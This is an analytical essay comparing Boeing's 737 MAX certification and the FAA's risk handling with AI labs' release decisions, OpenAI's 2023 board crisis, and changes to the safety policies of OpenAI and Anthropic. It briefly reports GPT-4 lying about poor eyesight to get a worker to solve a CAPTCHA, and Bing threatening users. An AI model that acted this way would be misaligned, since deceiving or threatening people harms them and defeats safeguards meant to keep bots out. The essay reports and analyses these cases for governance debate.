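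Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked about it. At a meeting with American Airlines' pilots on 27 November, Boeing officials said a software fix might take six weeks. One official added that the only thing worse than such a tragedy "would be another one".

The FAA completed a formal risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. Its specialists estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. They expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft. The committee puts the fleet's lifetime at 30 years, but Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft immediately.

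One explanation is that the forecast of 15 crashes covered decades of flying without a fix, and the FAA expected to have a fix by July 2019. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to some 230 aircraft-years, so by this rough calculation the chance of another crash before the fix would have been about 2.5%. An official could accept that risk without ignoring the analysis, although few passengers would probably have accepted it.

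But the estimate depended on how pilots would behave. The FAA assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before it crashed, and that crew survived because a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told them which switches to use. Neither that crew nor the one that crashed had seen the directive, which might have helped them. Still, if 10 crews in 100 had failed instead of one, the chance of another crash by July would have been above 20%. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed, but they could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying, and they switched the power back on.

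The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had seen the analysis, so it is unclear who weighed these odds. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. When asked, he said the single sensor and the other discoveries had not raised serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019 he briefed DeFazio, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

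In 2022, a National Academies of Sciences panel reviewed the FAA's method for assessing risk and proposed 13 improvements. The agency still declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis of the 737 MAX with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### China first, the United States last

China's aviation regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues". Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured President Trump by telephone that the aircraft was safe. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the United States followed later that day, citing satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes.

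The regulators had much the same facts but placed the burden of proof differently. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before acting. The Chinese regulator thought two similar crashes of a new model within five months were reason enough to ground it until someone showed it was safe.

Some commentators suspected that China had motives other than safety. It was in a trade war with the United States, and a state-owned manufacturer, COMAC, was developing a competitor to the 737. Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA had cleared it, although the pandemic had also reduced demand. But China had nearly 100 MAXs, more than any other country, so the grounding was expensive for its own airlines. The European Union also had a commercial interest, because of Airbus. Singapore and Australia had no large airliner manufacturer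 to protect and grounded the MAX a day after China did, so concern for safety was enough to justify the decision, even if Chinese officials also had other motives.

### Pressure, choice and habit

The committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. FAA employees partly agreed. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49% of respondents expected that safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report them. Bahrami had worked for an aerospace trade group that represents Boeing before he returned to the FAA in 2017, but he had no part in certifying the MAX.

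Competition explains why Boeing hurried in 2011 better than it explains the decisions of 2018. By then Airbus had sold years of future A320neo production, so an airline that cancelled its MAX orders would have faced a long wait for replacements. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, some 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. A chief executive who cared only about profit should have paid for the simulators if he had understood the danger. The people who made the smaller decisions had schedules to meet and would not have to pay the $20 billion themselves.

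In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation for an earlier disaster. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, they and their managers accepted a little more damage as normal. By 1986 they could approve a dangerous launch without breaking their own rules or thinking themselves reckless. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It fits the reviews after the Lion Air crash, in which Boeing and the FAA listed the tests that Boeing had skipped and found no violation of the rules, but not the meeting of June 2013, where employees knew that a plain description of MCAS would invite more scrutiny and chose a different one.

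### The reform of 2020 and the comparison with AI

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, requiring simulator training for pilots and new software that compares readings from both sensors. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each authorised representative, and must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates decisions on critical features. The law also punishes managers who pressure representatives, and protects employees who report problems.

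Congress kept the system of delegation, however, and soon relaxed one of the new requirements. The FAA had let Boeing leave a modern crew-alerting system out of the MAX because it would be expensive and impractical to install. The 2020 law barred such exceptions for airliners certified after December 2022. When two further versions of the MAX were not certified in time, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

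AI labs also do much of their own safety testing, and outsiders depend on what the labs disclose. Unlike Boeing's representatives, who had a formal duty to the FAA, most employees who test a lab's models have no such duty to any regulator. People who propose licensing AI models the way governments license aircraft would therefore have to decide whom the testers work for.

The comparison with AI is weaker on the science, because aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident investigations and flight recordings. They also have a numerical standard, under which a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No one can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. Even in aviation, the calculation failed where it depended on a guess about how people behave under stress, and an AI evaluator has to guess about users, attackers and the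 model itself. Stopping the use of an AI model may also be harder. Regulators grounded all 387 MAXs within three days of the second crash, but they could not withdraw every copy of an open-weights model.

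## OpenAI under competition, 2022–2025

OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to release GPT-4, whereas Boeing had needed the FAA's to sell the 737 MAX. OpenAI still spent about seven months testing the language model and adding safeguards between finishing its training in August 2022 and releasing it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could acquire money and copy itself to new computers without help. GPT-4 couldn't, but in one test, by claiming to have poor eyesight, it got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

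OpenAI also asked forecasters how its choices about releasing GPT-4 would affect the race between labs. They expected competitors to speed up less if OpenAI waited another six months and publicized the release less. OpenAI went ahead in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already led Google and Microsoft to rush to release AI products.

### ChatGPT and its competitors

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an older model, on 30 November 2022. A year later, *The Atlantic* reported that OpenAI's leaders had given staff about two weeks to launch it because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, by its own account partly to avoid starting a race. If both accounts are right, OpenAI hurried to beat a competitor that was holding back. OpenAI's fear was still reasonable, since Anthropic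 could have decided to release Claude at any time.

OpenAI's board did not know about the launch of ChatGPT in advance, so the directors had little chance to stop it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) covered the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who helped found it and now owns a competitor. One director, Helen Toner, testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Another, Shivon Zilis, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about this.

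Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that LaMDA still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google, and that he would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red". In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google had promised in a company presentation to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. The *Times* reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because Bard gave inaccurate and dangerous answers. The manager in charge of the reviews replied that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether to proceed.

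Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It said it had worked with OpenAI on safeguards against harmful content, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days Bing had threatened users and urged a journalist to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. Microsoft had tested the model on users in India without waiting for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. In 2024 it at first denied this to the *New York Times*, then admitted it.

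Google's reversal is the clearest sign that competition lowered a company's standard for release. Google had judged its chatbot unready, but it released Bard less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had also been cautious for a commercial reason, because a mistake could damage its search engine's reputation. When an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

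### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The non-profit's directors had a duty not to investors but to its mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Most were independent directors, who held no equity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, but had no seat on the board. No shareholder could vote the directors out, and a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

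On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as their chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Three more people, including the director of research, left within hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

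Microsoft had almost no warning. In its first statement, quoted by O'Brien (2023), the company said it remained committed to Murati and her team. But over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back, and Murati joined them. The directors reportedly asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether he would merge the two companies and take charge, but he declined. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. A few hours later, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

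On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, although some employees later told *Business Insider* that few had wanted to go. Employees also had money at stake, because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. A mass departure would probably have ended the sale.

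Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board.

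### Why the board lost

Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves against the pressure of profit. The events give their argument considerable support. The directors had all the legal power they needed to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his successor, and Microsoft could offer the staff the same work, with the same computers, under Altman. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

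The other explanation is that the board had evidence it could have used but handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting material for the directors on Altman's alleged "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. He had given them a 52-page memo based largely on material from Murati. Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described resistance to oversight and repeated crises caused by Altman's conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

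Almost none of this reached the employees in November 2023. Toner has said that the directors planned in secret because Altman would have fought back, but that does not explain why they stayed silent once he was doing so. Murati wanted him reinstated despite her complaints, because she thought nobody could trust the board's process. She also had a career at OpenAI to protect, whereas Shear had been in the job for only hours and had been chosen by the directors themselves. If they could not satisfy him, they were unlikely to persuade 700 people whose shares depended on Altman's return.

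The staff could force a reversal so quickly because of Microsoft's offer and the share sale, and the board's silence explains why so few of them opposed it. Nobody can know how many would still have signed had they read Sutskever's memo, so the crisis does not show that money will always defeat a board. It is also an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Zilis complained that the public never learned what the firm had found. Directors who wanted to stop a model because of alarming test results could at least show the staff those results, but they would still need enough employees to accept the decision.

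### Departures and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team called Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Sutskever and the team's other leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

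Later that year OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that she could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She also thought the huge amounts of computing power OpenAI bought were necessary for its commercial products, but not necessarily for its mission.

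Employees who left OpenAI risked losing a lot of money if they wanted to remain free to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI stopped enforcing such agreements after *Vox* revealed them in May 2024, and Altman apologised.

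In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o, a faster successor to GPT-4, into a single week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days with a new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

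This reply is partly convincing, because a model that differs little from its predecessor does not need seven months of new tests, and automated tests can run in hours. But automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for, and the problems in GPT-4 took two months to find, which suggests that experts also need time to explore. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI released another model, GPT-4.1, that same April without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

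### A clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published a month after the board crisis, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 revision dropped the "medium" level and allowed the release of models with "High" capabilities if their safeguards were good enough. The practical change was smaller than it sounds, because the old version also let safeguards lower a dangerous model's risk score to an acceptable level, though Goldman and Kahn presented the revision as a loosening.

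The competitor clause was a more important addition. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the other developer did, judge that adjusting its own requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

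The full framework is broader than this summary. It also covers a competitor that has developed a dangerous system but not released it, though OpenAI would have trouble confirming that. OpenAI also tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk already posed by other companies' models whenever the group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's conduct could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement.

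The argument for the clause is that one lab's safeguards add little if the danger is already available elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI and two other labs have models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the chance of an attack is 1% a year while all three use strong safeguards. (All figures here are invented.) If one of the other labs drops its safeguards, the chance rises to 10%. Attackers would gain little from a second unguarded model, so if OpenAI followed, the chance might rise only to 10.5%. By keeping its safeguards, OpenAI would prevent only half a percentage point of risk while turning away legitimate users.

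But the third lab can now make the same argument, perhaps more easily, since it can cite two competitors. If it follows, the chance of an attack might reach 10.8%. Each lab can then say that restoring its own safeguards would achieve almost nothing, although together they have made an attack almost 11 times as likely. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit how far it loosened its own safeguards, but everyone else would still be measuring themselves against the least careful developer. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar clause.

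The argument is also stronger for misuse than for harm a model causes on its own. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, whereas each additional uncontrolled model adds another chance of an accident. The clause doesn't distinguish between these dangers, so OpenAI would have to do so when judging the overall risk.

Max Tegmark told Goldman and Kahn that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". AI Lab Watch was more positive in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It called the new version clearly better organised than the old one, but considered its rules on safeguards too vague to be much of a commitment. Some accounts make the clause sound worse than it is. Rodriguez (2026) attributes the sentence "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well" to OpenAI's rules, but it does not appear in them and leaves out all the conditions. Her argument that no company wants to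 slow down first is better supported.

In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weights model, V3.2, and published no evidence that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* warned that this strengthened the argument for American companies to cut corners. It also said the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, in which case the release would not have met the terms of OpenAI's clause. OpenAI had not publicly invoked the clause by the end of 2025.

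### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3, its strongest model so far, in November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites a person briefed on OpenAI's thinking, who said Altman viewed new competitors as a "pandemic" to fight before they could spread. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but its website visits had fallen slightly in November, to 5.8 billion, while Gemini's had risen 14% to 1.35 billion. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put OpenAI's share of the business market at 27%, behind Anthropic's 40%. OpenAI disputed those figures. It hoped to raise another $100 billion, so it had to persuade investors as well as customers that it was still ahead.

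The memo moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT for about eight weeks and delayed projects including advertising, online shopping and AI agents. Altman was giving up some short-term revenue to protect OpenAI's main product. None of the reports lists safety work among the delayed projects.

Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but had not determined the date. Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo. Simo also said OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety procedures. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for more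 time to improve the model, but the article does not report that they were worried about safety. There is therefore strong evidence that competition made OpenAI hurry, but only weak evidence that it skipped safety tests for GPT-5.2.

Altman had also overestimated the threat. Within two weeks of the memo, he said Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared", Keegan reports in *Altman*. GPT-5.2 had barely come out, so it can't have been the main reason for the limited impact. The mistake did fairly little harm, because OpenAI could resume the delayed projects a few weeks later, and Altman did not see it as a reason to react more slowly next time. He thought it was good to be "paranoid" about competitors and expected to declare a code red once or twice a year, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI declared code red multiple times*.

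## Anthropic's promise to pause and what became of it

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic finished training its chatbot, Claude. The company was a year old and had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept testing Claude internally instead of releasing it, partly because he did not want to set off a race. That decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. Amodei told the magazine in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but also said it was "not totally clear-cut".

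The race began even though Anthropic was holding back. OpenAI's leaders reportedly rushed out ChatGPT to beat Claude, but they evidently didn't know that Anthropic was waiting, so its restraint couldn't reassure them.

Still, the decision gave Anthropic a reputation for putting safety above money, and its strategy depends on that reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a race to the top. He hopes that a careful company that also succeeds will push competitors to raise their standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

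### The policy of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from an AI lab. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its then-current models at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, would be at ASL-3 and need stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever scaling outpaced its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, as Amodei had hoped.

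Anthropic first fell short of a smaller promise in the policy, which was to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully met the earlier commitment. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did say which capabilities would require ASL-4, but the policy still lacked the detailed tests it had promised to warn that a model was approaching that level. Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the main list of revisions, so most readers could easily have missed it.

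In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) made a good argument for letting companies revise such promises. He compared them to the rough first version of a software product. Mature research on AI risk could take decades, so he thought companies should start with imperfect commitments and improve them as they learned. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon afterwards. His argument works well for changes that follow from better knowledge of the risks, but less well for changes made because competitors are close, since a lab can lose its lead without learning anything new about safety.

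### Delay only with a lead

Anthropic's policy had always allowed for other developers' conduct, but over three versions the exception grew.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How others' conduct could change that |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | When its safety procedures lagged behind its models | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments |
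| October 2024 | When it lacked the safeguards required for a capability | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the capability, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | As needed to keep its safety standard | The commitment to delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

Under version 3.0, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the 2023 text, the duty to stop was the same however far ahead a lab was.

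Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful lab paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how he would find out that he was wrong.

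The critics' main objection is that a lab most needs a promise to pause when competitors are close, because that is when it is most tempted to cut corners. Version 3.0 removes the commitment in that situation. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic decides whether a few months is a "significant lead". The commitment may still mean something if it is, but otherwise it will almost never apply to anyone. Max Tegmark, the campaigner who accused all the labs of succumbing to incentives, called Anthropic the "most striking" case because it had talked so much about safety.

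Anthropic is right that pausing alone achieves less than pausing together, but it still achieves something. In Gan's model of three labs, one that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Anthropic can still choose to pause without a lead over other labs, but it is no longer obliged to. An employee or trustee who wanted to stop a model could once have pointed to a written promise, but now has to persuade the executives that stopping is wise.

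### Refusing the military

At about the same time, Anthropic resisted pressure from the United States government. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Later that day the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. In March government lawyers told a federal court in California that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security".

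OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have done little to limit what the military could do, even though it changed the supplier.

It also seems to have cost Anthropic less than its leaders had reason to fear. The company's contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, against 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion. The label was a bigger threat, because companies that sell to the military might have dropped Claude too. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Nobody at Anthropic could have counted on that growth in February, when the president was attacking the company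 by name.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic probably gave up more by restricting Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 it said Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. An unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to the software blog Tech Trenches.

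On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It warned that many other companies might have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). The warning was reasonable, since by August OpenAI was worried about how good its own upcoming model, Astra, might be at cyberattacks.

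The usual argument against one lab pausing alone is weaker here. A hospital that repairs a flaw in May is still protected from it in November, when another lab releases a comparable model. Anthropic could therefore do some lasting good by delaying a few months, even if it expected every competitor to catch up.

In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so four months is a large part of a model's commercial life. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others. But he also blames customers' dislike of several Claude models and a data retention problem, which had nothing to do with holding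 back Mythos. Anthropic's fastest reported growth also came while Mythos was restricted. An outsider can't put a figure on what Anthropic lost without knowing how far ahead it was in February.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. The public version followed on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the page count alone doesn't prove much. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*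 that long lists are common.

Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could harm its business. In 2023 it had promised to pause in precisely that situation. It also disclosed that it had "recently" delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. It said safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that did without them.

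Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, examined the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building more capable ones, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

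He also explained that the founders will keep control by jointly holding one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters however many shares the company sells. Outside shareholders can sell their stock but can't outvote the founders, so Amodei can't plausibly claim that investors would dismiss him for slowing down. Anthropic could also afford to wait, as it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

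A long pause would be much harder to afford. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to spending at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace. It must pay this regardless of business conditions. Anthropic signed these contracts voluntarily, but they give its leaders a much stronger reason to keep selling better models.

### The measures of 30 November

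Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised about $81 billion, the most ever in a first sale of shares to the public. Eleven days later Amodei published the second part of his essay on slowing AI development. Besides proposals for other companies and for Congress, it contained several measures that Anthropic was taking alone:

- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.
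- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.
- It put off the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards.
- It limited the internal use of one model while testing continued.

The pause did not cover all of Anthropic's work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the pretraining delay, and that Amodei said they would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it. During the 14 days, staff may use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work. Anthropic also kept releasing new models to customers throughout the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

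Anthropic did use the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. That number is alarming for a company whose models are worth stealing, though Amodei said AI was finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

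Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "substantial", since American labs are seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and are even closer to each other. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continued. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

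The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule as AI took over its own development, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, under generous assumptions about how strictly labs applied it.

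Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it. *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report carried by Global News, attributes the difference to pressure on the labs from investors and competitors. During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvement over it. Even so, the rule restricts the activity that Anthropic had described to investors as essential to its survival. It also goes further than version 3.0 requires, if a lead of a few months doesn't count as significant.

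### Could an outsider check?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pretraining delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they won't see the run begin, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. A company could in principle plan to start in January, claim it had meant to start in November and take credit for the delay.

The prospectus makes that unlikely. Anthropic disclosed a delay in it five weeks before the essay, and a false statement there could lead to lawsuits and penalties. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay and accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But the prospectus doesn't show how long the delay was, or whether Anthropic could have started in November anyway.

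Embedded evaluators could find out more. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It reported that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR's work was an outside check on the AI-driven progress Amodei wanted to slow, but not on the delay. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz says the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

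An evaluator with access to planning documents and computing records could confirm the November date and see when the January run began. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because records could show which projects used a new model, but someone would still have to decide whether each project was safety work. For example, Anthropic is improving its training data to make its models better aligned, and the same changes might well make them more capable. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone checking Anthropic's own 14-day wait or publishing a record of it.

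### What the share price shows

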